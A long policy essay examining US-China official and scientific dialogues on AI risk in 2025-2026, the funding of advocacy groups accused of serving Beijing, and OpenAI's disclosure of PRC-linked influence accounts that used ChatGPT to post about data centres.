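*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, a 2025 study, looked for subjects on which talks might do better. Saad Siddiqui, a researcher at the Safe AI Forum who had signed the Venice statement, wrote it with several colleagues. They read more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in the original languages. They sorted the contents with a scheme adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, and compared which risks the documents named and how each country proposed to govern them.

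Siddiqui and his colleagues found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. In documents from both countries, they found concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for consulting many kinds of people and organisations, and interest in using AI itself to improve safety. They concluded that the two countries had concrete opportunities to cooperate despite their rivalry.

The method is good for finding subjects that neither delegation will refuse to discuss, but less useful for predicting what a delegation will ask for once talks begin. The officials who met in Geneva had plenty of common topics, yet the talks still drifted towards trade. Agreement about unreliable software also falls short of agreement about systems that escape control. Reliability may still be a sensible place to begin, and MacCarthy and Schonander include it on their own short list for official talks,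 in cases where a faulty model could do catastrophic damage to infrastructure.

### From the Beijing summit to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, announced that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue. The announcements contained little detail, and the first talks were four months away.

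The AI safety talks that the US and China planned for mid-September were due to be the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI in Trump's second term, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Instead, the two teams discussed AI in New York during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met there on 20 September. The sides agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

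Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. A channel may still help in a crisis without those details settled, provided somebody on each side is willing to use it.

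The next meeting of the dialogue was due by November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met there nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. This promise goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement but is similar in kind, and Bessent described no means of checking it. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives Xi's more general position that the two countries should communicate about AI's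 security risks and keep the technology under human control.

Trump meanwhile told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. By early December, the governments had a dialogue, a planned channel and a broad promise about military decisions, but they do not appear to have published any shared test, limit on a model or list of incidents to report.

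Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* had anticipated this in July, arguing that endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless agencies in both countries can evaluate models, define thresholds and carry out decisions. Without that capacity, the result could be as disappointing as if China had acted in bad faith.

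### The hawkish argument once Trump was talking

Before the April panel, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute had objected to partnering with the Chinese Communist Party to discuss AI's dangers. Applied to everyone, that objection would also have ruled out Bessent's talks. When a Republican president was about to host Xi, Andrew Harding, a policy analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, wrote about the talks. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) set conditions for them, without calling them naive or telling the administration to stay away.

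He started from the view that the two countries were locked in a structural rivalry that no summit would end. He accepted that regular meetings had made the relationship more predictable. But he thought stability could become a trap if it held back American responses while Chinese pressure continued, and he wanted Washington to define stability as the absence of Chinese coercion, not the continuation of meetings.

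Harding then turned to Beijing's record since May. China had promised to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases had only recently picked up. A sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly falling apart. Shortly after the summit, China had detained Min Zin, an American researcher attending an academic conference at the Chinese government's invitation. Harding cited the case as a wrongful detention, but it also matters to organisers of Track II meetings, because a guest's safety in China depends on the host government.

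Harding judged the United States well ahead of China in hardware and software, and cited analysts who expected Chinese AI developers to remain short of computing power for another 24 to 36 months. Selling China more advanced chips would close the gap sooner and could strengthen its army and intelligence services. Beijing might offer safety commitments in return, but Harding advised officials to doubt that guardrails would constrain China if nobody could enforce or verify them. He therefore urged Trump to reject any agreement that weakened controls on advanced chips or the equipment for making them.

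Together, these steps make a strong case against what Singer calls "chips for safety", a deal in which Washington eases export controls in return for Beijing's promise of safer AI. Beijing could later let its promise lapse without anyone noticing, and the chips already in Chinese data centres would keep working.

The evidence about broken promises is weaker, for much the same reason as the Manus case. Buying soybeans is a favour to American farmers, whereas a safety agreement would protect China too, though Beijing might still cheat if it thought the danger remote. If Harding is right that China's shortage of computing power will end within three years, much of the American leverage will end with it, which is an argument for seeking a verifiable agreement soon. A hawk can answer that the United States would gain more from using those years to stay ahead than from using them to bargain.

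### Time, relief and status

Both governments made it easy to confuse AI safety with trade. Bessent runs the AI talks and also negotiates tariffs, whereas security officials and diplomats had led the American side in Geneva. According to Fudan University, Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, boarded the president's plane at a refuelling stop in Alaska on the way to the May summit. Anyone worried about a bargain over chips had reason to pay attention to who attended.

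But no such bargain has appeared. Trump had agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, in December 2025, five months before the talks were announced. After Shenzhen, the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, as Bessent confirmed in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A spying scandal involving Huang had put the administration under pressure to look firm (China called the allegations groundless), so the new restrictions may not indicate how the administration will act in calmer months. They do show that an upcoming meeting about AI did not stop it from tightening controls.

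In September Xiao, one of Beijing's supporters of dialogue, made a subtler request than relief, writing that talks would go better if governments avoided new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before them. Because Trump and Xi were meeting every two or three months, even this courteous-sounding request, if applied before each meeting, could have stopped Washington from acting for much of the year. The critics' worry about time is well founded here, even if Xiao did not intend that effect. In November the Commerce Department took the kind of action Xiao had asked governments to avoid, and the summit still went ahead.

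Harding's paper includes a better example of delay, though one unrelated to AI. A White House review was still delaying a Taiwan arms package worth more than $14 billion, after Trump had described such sales as a good negotiating chip with China. An official record linking a similar delay in an export rule to the AI dialogue would be strong evidence for the critics.

Beijing has gained some status. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators portrayed the planned talks as a sign that Washington feared falling behind in AI. But some of them also thought the United States was using the talks to its own advantage. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that discussions of AI safety could become another attempt to contain China, according to Thorbecke. Some commentators in each country suspect the other of using safety talks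 to win the AI race.

Xiao admitted that by September Beijing had not publicly stated a clear agenda or specific objectives for the dialogue, although it has called for substantive technical discussion. This helps the critics more than anything above, because Americans have had to guess from China's conduct whether it is seeking safety, chips or simply a calmer relationship.

### Talks without a bargain

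People who favour talks mostly agree with the hawks that Washington should not trade chips for safety promises. Singer wrote that Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026 as it had in 2024, and that a grand bargain to calm the whole AI rivalry was neither realistic nor desirable. Thorbecke opposed offering tariff truces or chip access in return for safety promises. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted export controls kept out of the talks. So the dispute over chips is mainly with Beijing, and perhaps with a president who likes deals, and much less with the American advocates whom critics call naive.

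Singer proposes starting with testing. Officials could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix faults before release. They should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology that might increase the danger. He wants AI companies to advise the government on those limits, and officials to remember that the companies have their own interests.

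MacCarthy and Schonander would also have the talks cover cyberattacks and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but leave out American pressure on China's open models and Chinese access to the most capable American ones. Above all, they want each government to explain how it assesses and reduces a risk, then act on what it learned for its own reasons, rather than negotiate. They take the idea from Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, who calls it working in parallel. Former US officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) thought such talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China would presumably want to learn the same about the United States.

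This design avoids the hawks' strongest objection, because neither country makes a promise it could break or gives anything up in return for one. But it leaves out most of what the scientists asked for in Beijing and Venice, since two governments that only exchange methods can both keep building the systems that the red lines would prohibit.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter export controls, would seek a more ambitious agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as seeking agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. He too would keep chips out of the talks. McGuire is a hawk on China, yet he wants more from cooperation on this point than the doves do.

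An agreement of that kind would need verification, which the official talks have hardly begun to address. Thorbecke argued that trust was unrealistic and that each side should instead learn enough about the other's fears and precautions to avoid assuming the worst. That is a reasonable aim for a first year of talks, but it would not satisfy Harding, because a government can describe its precautions accurately in one meeting and abandon them before the next. Inspectors or technical monitors would have to be able to detect a forbidden training run or the release of an untested model, and the United States would have to accept the same checks on its own companies.

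## Following the money

A payment from Beijing to an American group would be much better evidence of influence than an official post or a shared opinion. Since late 2025, several advocacy organisations in the United States have searched for such payments and published grant lists, extracts from tax returns and totals in the billions. The money they traced was mostly Swiss, British or American. In the two reports that House Republicans later took up, none of the money went to a group that holds talks with Chinese scientists.

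### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's three channels

Sam Lyman's report for the Bitcoin Policy Institute appeared on 18 May 2026, less than three weeks after Sanders's panel. Lyman began by conceding that making AI safe "must be a top priority" and that the United States and China might one day have to negotiate about it. He objected that, in the meantime, foreigners were shaping the American debate through three channels.

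Lyman cited Chinese state media, including a CGTN video from October 2025 that blamed data centres for rising energy prices and articles with similar complaints in China Daily and Global Times the following spring. He also cited RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which promoted campaigns to ban data centres in four American states. He thought an "asymmetry" revealed the operation, because the Chinese state pays up to half the energy costs of its own AI data centres while its outlets warn Americans about theirs. This is good evidence of hypocrisy, but the outlets publish under their own names, and Lyman did not show that they paid any American.

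Neville Roy Singham, the American businessman in Shanghai, is a more serious case. He calls himself a socialist and used to be a consultant for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Between 2017 and 2023 he put about $278 million into six American nonprofits, according to a Fox News review of tax filings that Lyman relied on. They include the People's Forum, the think tank Tricontinental, and CodePink, an anti-war group that Singham's wife, Jodie Evans, co-founded. Tricontinental has argued against American chip controls since 2021, and it opened one newsletter with a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's attack on the controls. CodePink, which gets about a quarter of its budget from Singham's organisations, presents its campaign against data centres as resistance to a "new Cold War on China".

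Singham's network clearly shares some of Beijing's aims, and Beijing has made some use of it. Three days after the New York Times exposed the network in 2023, the state news agency Xinhua publicised a letter defending it. But to show that the network acts on Beijing's behalf, Lyman would have needed evidence of a payment or an instruction from Beijing to Singham, and his American figures trace money only from Singham onward. Singham could have afforded the gifts without help, since he sold his software company, Thoughtworks, in 2017 for a reported $785 million, according to the companion site for the Bitcoin Policy Institute's figures.

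Lyman also saw a sign of coordination in two articles that outlets in the network published on the same day in March 2026. One criticised American bans on AI chips, and the other attacked Anthropic's Claude and a Palantir system over their part in the war on Iran. Articles on such different subjects are poor evidence of coordination, though two outlets that openly share a funder may well coordinate. The network's reach may also be modest. Fox News began its story on Lyman's report with a CodePink video against a Utah data centre, and the video had 356 likes by the next afternoon.

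The largest sums came from foreign billionaires. By Lyman's count, six charitable bodies with foreign ties had given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. Two bodies founded by the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave about $700 million of it, and the Oak Foundation in Geneva, founded by the British billionaire Alan Parker, gave more than $750 million. Lyman wrote that a "significant portion" of the money now goes directly to the organisations driving the campaign against data centres.

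The only total he gave for such organisations came from the American Energy Institute, another advocacy group, which found that 12 American opponents of data centres had received more than $39 million from foreign donors. That is about 2 per cent of $2 billion, although the two counts may cover different donors and years. Several of the organisations Lyman named work mainly on climate or finance, so foreign donors probably gave much less than $39 million to fight data centres.

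### How the money is supposed to lead to the panel

Lyman called Sanders's panel the "culmination" of an influence campaign through all three channels. He linked the panel to China's government because Xue and Zeng had appeared in state media, and to Singham through Tricontinental, which he said shared Xue's view of chip controls. He linked the billionaires to Sanders because some of their grantees had called for a data-centre moratorium before Sanders introduced his bill for one.

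The three channels therefore all connect to Sanders. Lyman did not report that anybody from Singham's network or the foundations had suggested the panel, paid for it or chosen its guests. In his conclusion he claimed much less than "culmination" had implied, maintaining only that the streams had converged on one policy. He wrote that whether they formally coordinate was a question for the tax authorities, the intelligence agencies and those who enforce FARA, the law on foreign agents.

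Convergence is a weak test here because so many Americans had reached the same view. A Gallup poll from March 2026 found that 71 per cent would oppose an AI data centre in their own area. NPR's reporters wrote in *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Michigan Public, 2026) that Lyman had offered little direct evidence that the campaign existed or was having much effect. Portuondo similarly judged in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (2026) that neither Lyman's report nor one by a group called Power The Future established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign.

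### The Wyss grant, link by link

Lyman described one trail of money as the "cleanest single chain in the public record". It begins with a $1,255,000 grant from the Wyss Foundation to the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund in 2024 and ends with Sanders's bill.

The foundation's own published list confirms that a Swiss donor's foundation supported an American charity, but Lyman did not say what the money was for. A spokesperson for the foundation told Fox News that its grants to the organisations in the report "were for completely unrelated issues". The foundation has an obvious interest in saying so, but the dates support its claim. Wyss made the grant in 2024, and according to Power The Future's timeline, no national organisation called for a full moratorium on data centres until October 2025. A critic could answer that money for one campaign frees a group to spend its other money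 on another, which is true, but it applies equally to money from the group's American donors.

The next link is between the Education Fund and its sister organisation, Americans for Financial Reform, which signed a letter to Congress on 8 December 2025 demanding a national moratorium. The Education Fund is an American charity, or 501(c)(3). The two are close enough that most people would treat them as one group, so the link is sound, but it doesn't show that the grant paid for the signature.

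More than 230 organisations signed the letter, and it would have had much the same force without Americans for Financial Reform. Lyman named the group and five other signatories, including Greenpeace and 350.org, as recipients of money from Wyss or Oak, and there may be more. But Food & Water Watch, an environmental group in Washington, organised the letter, so its donors matter more than those of any other signatory.

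Power The Future's *Manufactured Outrage* (2026) lists Food & Water Watch's two largest institutional donors in 2023 as community foundations in Columbus, Ohio, and Santa Barbara, California, which together gave it $8.25 million. The money probably came through donor-advised funds, which let a wealthy person recommend a gift without appearing in the records. The donors could be foreign, but nobody has shown that they are. Anyone uneasy about anonymous money in politics has good reason to object to this arrangement, whatever the donors' nationality.

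The last link, from the letter to the bill, is the best supported. Sanders endorsed a moratorium nine days after the letter, and Food & Water Watch had just told NPR that it was talking with members of Congress. The bill came 107 days after the letter, and Lyman wrote that its main section closely matched the letter's demands. He took this speed as a sign of organised advocacy rather than a spontaneous movement. He was probably right, but it is ordinary lobbying for an American pressure group to persuade an American senator.

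Even if every link in the chain were sound, it would lead back to a Swiss billionaire, not to Beijing. Lyman did connect the Oak Foundation to China, noting that it had funded groups that tried to reduce pollution from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and that one of these groups is based in Beijing. But that money went from Geneva to Beijing. The grants may show that Oak was comfortable working with the Chinese government, but they do not show that China had paid Oak.

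### The names in the reports

The web version of Lyman's report names left-wing media, anti-war groups, environmental groups and campaigners for financial reform as recipients. It does not name the Future of Life Institute or any organiser of dialogues with China, such as the Safe AI Forum or Concordia AI, as a recipient. The closest it comes to an AI policy body is the AI Now Institute, which wrote a guide to stopping data centres through state and local policy. Lyman described that part of the campaign as domestic.

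The report made much of the April panel but oddly omitted the Future of Life Institute, whose president, Max Tegmark, was one of the four speakers. Anyone who thought that foreign money lay behind the panel should have looked at the institute's donors before those of a financial reform group.

Lyman's sequel, published in June, was even further removed from AI safety, as it was about the Party for Socialism and Liberation, a small American party that, by Lyman's count, had campaigned against data centres in 14 states. He said the party had played a critical part in stalling about $23.6 billion of investment. The party is not among the six nonprofits in the $278 million total, so those payments do not show that Singham funds it. None of the 34 key figures that the institute published from the two reports concerns the finances of an AI safety group.

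More than half of the $23.6 billion is one project, a $12 billion data centre in DeForest, Wisconsin. Power The Future cited the same project as an example of the Sierra Club's influence, because local opponents used tactics found in a guide that the environmental group's Wisconsin branch had helped to write. Socialists and environmentalists may both have helped the opposition, but residents had also built a Facebook group with 4,000 members. Each report gave most of the credit to the national organisation its author was investigating.

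In Monterey Park, California, another of the sequel's cases, about 86 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centres. The party was one of six partners in the coalition behind the ban. A small socialist party can gather signatures, but it is unlikely to have persuaded so many voters.

Power The Future's own report, from April, names no AI safety group either. In it, Power The Future accuses the Sierra Club, Food & Water Watch and environmental law firms mainly of working for the Democratic Party. The foreign links it describes are again mostly to Wyss. The report lists three payments: $9.5 million from his foundation to the New Venture Fund in 2019, $100,000 from that fund to the Sierra Club Foundation in its 2023 financial year, and $3.84 million from the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a related body, to the Sierra Club in 2024. Power The Future says these "are not inferences" but entries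 on tax returns.

The payments are on the returns, but the connection between them is an inference. The second grant came four years after the first. The New Venture Fund gave money to 823 recipients in 2023, and the third payment came from a different fund. Wyss has also given heavily to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, so some of his money may well have reached the Sierra Club. But a second Fox News report, sympathetic to Power The Future, acknowledged that it was unclear whether the donors had meant to oppose data centres.

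### Claims that grew in the retelling

Some of the accusations became more serious as people repeated them. In the body of his report, Lyman cited a document from a case about an Indian news site, in which the Delhi police accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. In his conclusion, he wrote that the payments in India "were judicially identified as flowing from the Chinese government". A police charge is an accusation not yet tested in court, and Lyman cited no judgment. The difference matters because the police document is the only evidence in his report of money coming from Beijing.

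The description of the $39 million also changed. Lyman reported, correctly as far as one can tell, that foreign donors had given this sum to 12 organisations. The Daily Wire described it as money that the movement against data centres had received from foreign billionaires, as if donors had given all of it for that cause.

Power The Future treated an official request in a similar way. The Environmental Protection Agency had asked the Justice Department to investigate whether environmental groups had received covert money from China and Russia. In the report's profile of the Sierra Club, Power The Future wrote that the group "has been under federal investigation". It was more careful in the press release, which Grant County Beat published, and called the campaign "potentially foreign-backed".

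Kevin O'Leary, the investor and television personality behind a Utah data centre, claimed that two organisations in the state were "cells" working for the Chinese government. An employee of one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, recalled him alleging that millions of dollars were involved. NPR's reporters checked the group's tax documents and found that it had taken in about $200,000 in 2024, roughly the same as in each of the previous ten years. Tax returns cannot rule out a hidden payment to an individual, but they make it very hard to believe that millions went through the group's accounts. The other organisation, a political consultancy, also denied taking foreign money.

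### Who funds the Safe AI Forum

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) has the clearest funding record of the groups accused of naivety or worse. Its largest known donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists two grants to SAIF totalling $1,167,513 for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists another $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, both for the IDAIS meetings. These donors are all American.

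Together the grants come to about $1.6 million, less than 1 per cent of what Singham gave his six nonprofits. They are good evidence of who wanted the meetings to happen, but they are not a complete account of SAIF's income. A list of grants would also not show help in kind, such as a Chinese host paying for a conference hall in Beijing or Shanghai. SAIF could settle whether it received such help by publishing the costs of each meeting and who paid them.

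SAIF's own tax record is also short. It is an American charity, according to the Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, so it has to file public returns. But *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* explains that it was a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI until 2025, which means that FAR.AI received and accounted for its money. Power The Future described fiscal sponsorship as part of an "architecture of deliberate opacity". The arrangement can hide a donor, but new charities also use it to avoid having to set up their own accounts. Two major donors have published their grants to SAIF.

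### The Future of Life Institute and Concordia AI

The Future of Life Institute is more exposed to the complaint about foreign billionaires than any group in Lyman's report. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and consisted of tokens then worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By the standard Lyman applied to Wyss, this is a large foreign donation to an organisation that openly campaigns to slow AI.

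Buterin's gift was not Chinese money, and nothing connects it with Beijing. It also came two years before the institute called for a pause on giant AI experiments. But the example shows that a donor's nationality is little evidence of whose interests the donor serves. An American who dislikes foreign funding of political campaigns can object to both Buterin and Wyss without suggesting that either man serves China.

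Concordia AI has published the least about its funding. It is a Chinese enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, so it has no American charity return that critics could inspect. It says it takes no government money, and nobody has produced evidence of a payment that contradicts this.

### The same donors, accused of the opposite

Some critics have named AI safety groups, but they mostly blamed American donors. In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Open Philanthropy of turning Americans against the technology with "propaganda money". His evidence, according to Fortune (2025), was a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The gap could have many causes, including what each country's media are allowed to publish and how people expect AI to affect their jobs.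 To support his accusation, Sacks would have had to show that American opinion changed after Open Philanthropy's grants, or that people were more optimistic in countries where it spent little.

Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* makes a longer case of the same kind and places the Future of Life Institute in a network of "front groups" and "captive think tanks". About $38 billion of the total has only been pledged, and the report expects tens of billions to come from shares that Anthropic's founders have promised to give away. The other $5.9 billion includes the $3.9 billion in grants that Coefficient Giving has made, although AI safety is only one of about a dozen causes it supports. The report argues that the network has the effect of helping Beijing by slowing American AI. It also devotes a page to "the China connection", which *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*,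 a post on the blog Pixel Envy, dismissed as "pretty weak".

Open Philanthropy is unlikely to be acting for Beijing. It has funded talks with Chinese scientists, but it has also funded the Georgetown centre that Jacobin linked to the American ban on chip exports, a policy Beijing strongly opposes. Funding either may have been poor judgement, but the grants do not follow a Chinese agenda.

An earlier accusation of foreign influence, by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, did not involve China. In 2024 he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain had been trying to shape American AI policy without registering as a foreign agent. Cruz had less to infer than Lyman did, because the centre was a foreign organisation that worked on AI policy. The charge still required proof that the centre's activities in the United States fell under the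 registration law.

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder, is a policy affiliate of the centre, according to GovAI. A critic today could easily use that to turn Cruz's complaint into one about China, but the affiliation does not show that any payment was made. Between them, critics have blamed British researchers, Swiss and British philanthropists, a Facebook co-founder and the Chinese Communist Party for what is often the same American demand for regulation.

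### The accusers' money

The accusers have interests of their own. NPR's reporters described the Bitcoin Policy Institute as a nonprofit that mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry. Before he worked for Scott Bessent at the Treasury, Lyman was public policy director at Riot Platforms, described in his biography as a "digital assets and AI infrastructure company". Limits on data centres could cost such a company a great deal. Lyman disclosed the job in that biography, which appears at the end of the report.

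Power The Future says it fights for American energy workers and, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, also describes its purpose as opposing pro-environment groups. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can campaign more freely than a charity and does not have to name its donors. In its report, the group argues that campaigners with honest motives "should have nothing to hide" about their funders, an argument that would also require Power The Future to name its own.

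The AI industry has also paid directly for warnings about China. Build American AI, an offshoot of the super PAC Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The journalist Taylor Lorenz later reported in Wired that a marketing agency, SM4, was offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video on Build American AI's behalf. She learned of the offer when the agency made it to her, according to Pixel Envy. Someone at the agency described the goal as subtly shifting public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans.

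IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* adds that the influencers were encouraged to talk about jobs, data privacy and national security. These concerns are real, and a paid message can be true, but viewers who do not know about the payment will mistake an industry's talking points for the influencer's own opinion. Lyman himself criticised the Sixteen Thirty Fund, Wyss's largest beneficiary, for running a secret programme of paid influencers.

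Two contributors to Leading the Future have a direct connection to the dispute over the April panel: Joe Lonsdale and Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm. Lonsdale and Andreessen may sincerely fear China, but they also stand to gain if voters come to associate AI regulation with Beijing. Neither man mentioned in his remarks about Sanders that he was helping to fund a campaign on the subject.

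On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which was set up to oppose Leading the Future in elections and also does not have to disclose its donors. Food & Water Watch dismissed the claims about China as "disingenuous attacks" tied to Big Tech, the same kind of argument from funding that its opponents use. Lyman's interests are a reason to check his figures, but the Wyss grant is real regardless of those interests.

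Lyman's first recommendation was that Congress require American nonprofits to disclose foreign money they use to influence policy. The proposal is sensible, and most of the groups that favour cooperation with China could accept it. SAIF would have little to report if its published grants are typical, and the Future of Life Institute would have to report gifts like Buterin's. The public would learn nothing about Concordia's clients, because Concordia is not an American nonprofit. Power The Future and Public First could still keep their American donors secret.

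## Detected influence operations and official investigations

Investigators have caught people in China posing as Americans to post against American AI. This is more direct evidence of Chinese conduct than any list of grants. The posts were about electricity bills, tariffs and OpenAI itself, and they drew almost no response. During the same months, members of Congress and the Justice Department began looking into foreign influence on AI policy. They mostly pursued the Singham network, and the law they hoped to use, the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), requires much more than holding the same opinions or appearing at the same events.

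### The accounts that OpenAI banned

On 10 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) explains how its investigators recognised them. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, asked for much of the output in English, and hid their location because OpenAI does not offer its models in China. They also had ChatGPT edit their internal work reports, so the investigators could read about their aims. The investigators then found the generated comments and pictures on X, posted by accounts that were probably fake.

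OpenAI named the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators produced short comments and comic strips claiming that data centres were raising electricity prices for ordinary families. In one case they used a regional newspaper's accurate report about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available when demand is high. They asked ChatGPT to blame the rising prices on data centres and AI, and posted the results beside links to real news stories. Many Americans would have agreed with the comments. The deception was mainly that the accounts posed as Americans from various backgrounds.

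The operators probably worked on the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The same accounts tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, including Li Ying, known online as "Teacher Li", though ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on him. Targeting dissidents makes a government client more likely, because few private customers would pay for such work, but it does not show that the leadership in Beijing ordered or knew of the posts about data centres.

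The second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", made cartoons and comments accusing the United States of using tariffs to dominate technology. The operators told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and to leave out Xi Jinping and any image of China. One of them called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. The operators' vocabulary resembled that of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish who employed them. Accounts that were probably part of the same network also spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had been stolen.

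None of the messages that OpenAI described concerned loss of control or promoted talks between American and Chinese scientists. The operators asked ChatGPT for material about household bills, such as a comic strip about electricity, when they could as easily have asked for material to frighten people about superintelligence and so slow American developers. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that covert Chinese propaganda is behind the case for cooperation on AI safety.

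OpenAI rated the activity Category One, the lowest of six levels on a scale of how far an influence operation spreads. The posts stayed on one platform, and most had little or no visible engagement. Axios also judged, in *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), that the campaigns did not seem to have worked. OpenAI depends on data centres and was itself a target, so it had reasons to exaggerate the threat, which makes its admission that the posts failed more believable. OpenAI did not publish the number of accounts or posts.

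However, OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models. It had reported in February that China's strategy for such operations favours Chinese open-weight models, which operators can run on their own computers. A more careful team would have used only those models and left no trace at OpenAI, so the two clusters may be a small and clumsy part of a larger effort.

OpenAI compared the false story about its users' data with an earlier campaign against rare-earth mining companies. In 2022 a network of fake accounts attacked Lynas, an Australian company planning a processing plant in Texas, and later attacked Canadian and American firms. Researchers concluded that the campaign aimed to damage competitors in an industry that China dominates. If the comparison is right, the operators were trying to hurt a rival industry and would gain little from a safety agreement that also restrained Chinese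 developers.

### Bots, testimony and public opinion

Three months later, on 15 September, Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute told a subcommittee of the House Foreign Affairs Committee about a much larger network. He testified that in August X had disclosed about 200,000 suspected fake accounts from China. About 200 of them had posted against American data centres, he said, according to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026). These accounts wrote about electricity prices, strain on the grid and environmental costs, much like the accounts OpenAI had banned. The 200 were only one in a thousand of the suspected accounts, so data centres were evidently a side interest for whoever ran the network, though 200 accounts can still matter if many people read them.

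Lyman also told the subcommittee that the Singham network had affected 21 local campaigns, which contributed to ten moratoriums, one permanent ban and four rejected or abandoned projects. As the cases in Wisconsin and California showed, such campaigns had many other supporters. Lyman acknowledged this more clearly than he had in May, saying that "two things can be true at once": a foreign campaign exists, and Americans have real concerns about data centres that deserve a hearing.

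Polls support the second half of that sentence. In one, by Gallup, 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. The opposition also comes from both parties. TechRadar's *Republicans call on FBI to investigate anti-data center sentiment* reported that Republicans led 55 per cent of it. Portuondo reported in June that the president of Utah's senate, a Republican, wanted a large project cut back, while New York's legislature was about to pass a one-year moratorium on some developments.

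Posts that almost nobody answered cannot have produced a majority of that size. Showing that China produced it would require evidence that a channel with a larger audience, such as state media or the outlets Singham funds, changed its followers' minds. Neither Lyman nor OpenAI offered a measurement of that effect.

Testimony from another witness, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, was more relevant to the groups that hold dialogues. He argued that Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university, think tank or activist, and has to cultivate relationships inside institutions that shape opinion and decisions. It can offer access to officials, research partners, data and money, and it can punish people by refusing them visas or pressuring their business.

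This is a real risk for an organisation like the Safe AI Forum, which could not do its main work if its staff lost their visas or its Chinese guests stopped coming. Such a group might soften its criticism of China even if nobody asked it to. Johnson's argument therefore applies to the middle form of the influence charge, that Beijing makes use of a group. One could test it by comparing what a group wrote about China before and after it gained such access. The published IDAIS statements became more specific over time about limits that would bind Chinese laboratories, the opposite of what Johnson's argument would predict. However, they do not mention the conduct of any Chinese company, which a critic could fairly question.

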